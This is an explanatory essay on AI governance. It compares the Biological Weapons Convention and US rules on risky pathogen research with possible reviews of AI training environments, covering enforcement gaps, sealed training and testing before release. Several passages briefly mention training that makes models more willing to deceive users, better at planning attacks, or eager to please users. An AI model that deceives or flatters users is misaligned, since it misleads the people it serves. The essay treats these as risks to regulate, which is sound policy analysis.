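The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits countries from developing or keeping biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful uses, so whether an agent is allowed depends on its purpose rather than on a list of banned germs. A laboratory may keep a little anthrax to test a vaccine, but a government could not plausibly justify keeping tonnes of it for that purpose. The same approach would allow a combat simulator to be used for training medics but not for training a weapon.

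The Biological Weapons Convention's purpose test transfers badly to AI training for two reasons. First, the quantity of a biological agent can indicate its purpose, but the number of copies of a trained policy can't, because one copy is enough and can become a million in an afternoon. Second, the countries that joined the convention gave up biological weapons altogether, so any hostile purpose is a violation, whereas armies may lawfully build AI for combat, and several do so openly. Governments would have to agree which military purposes to forbid before a purpose test could be enforced, and the talks in Geneva have not got that far.

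The Biological Weapons Convention shows how hard it is to enforce a ban. It came into force without inspectors, and negotiations to add them collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. The Soviet Union ran a secret programme in violation of it for many years, even though that programme was far larger than an AI training run on a few chips.

Rules on risky experiments with pathogens start from the expected effect instead. In 2011, two research teams revealed that they had made the H5N1 bird flu virus able to spread through the air between ferrets. They wanted to find out whether the virus could start a human pandemic, a purpose the convention allows, but many scientists feared an accident or a copycat. In 2012 the US government told its agencies to review research they conducted or funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. Reviewers were to look for seven kinds of result,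 such as making an agent more harmful, easier to transmit or resistant to treatment. The government has revised its rules several times since.

This applies the effect definition in advance, as a rule on training environments would need to do. A similar list for AI might include "makes the model more willing to deceive users" and "makes the model better at planning attacks". A university panel could consider both effects before an experiment, as biosafety committees do, and could ask that the training run on a machine from which nobody can copy the model.

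Reviewers of AI training environments would have less knowledge to draw on than reviewers of pathogen research, who have decades of findings about what makes a virus spread. Nobody can yet predict which environments will make a model deceitful. On present evidence, a panel might have stopped the Werewolves experiment, which reduced outright lies, and approved a chatbot that learns to please its users because it sounds harmless.

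A virus can escape during an experiment, so the review has to happen before the experiment starts. A model trained in a sealed simulator usually can't hurt anyone until somebody releases it, connects it to the internet or steals it. AI regulators therefore get a second chance to catch a dangerous model, by testing it between training and release. They lose that chance if the developer publishes the parameters as soon as training ends.

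Pathogen rules also work in large part because a laboratory that ignores them can lose its public grants. The same threat would work on a university that uses a government grant to train models on party games. But most large AI laboratories spend their investors' money, and a hobbyist with four chips has no grant, so the threat would not affect them.
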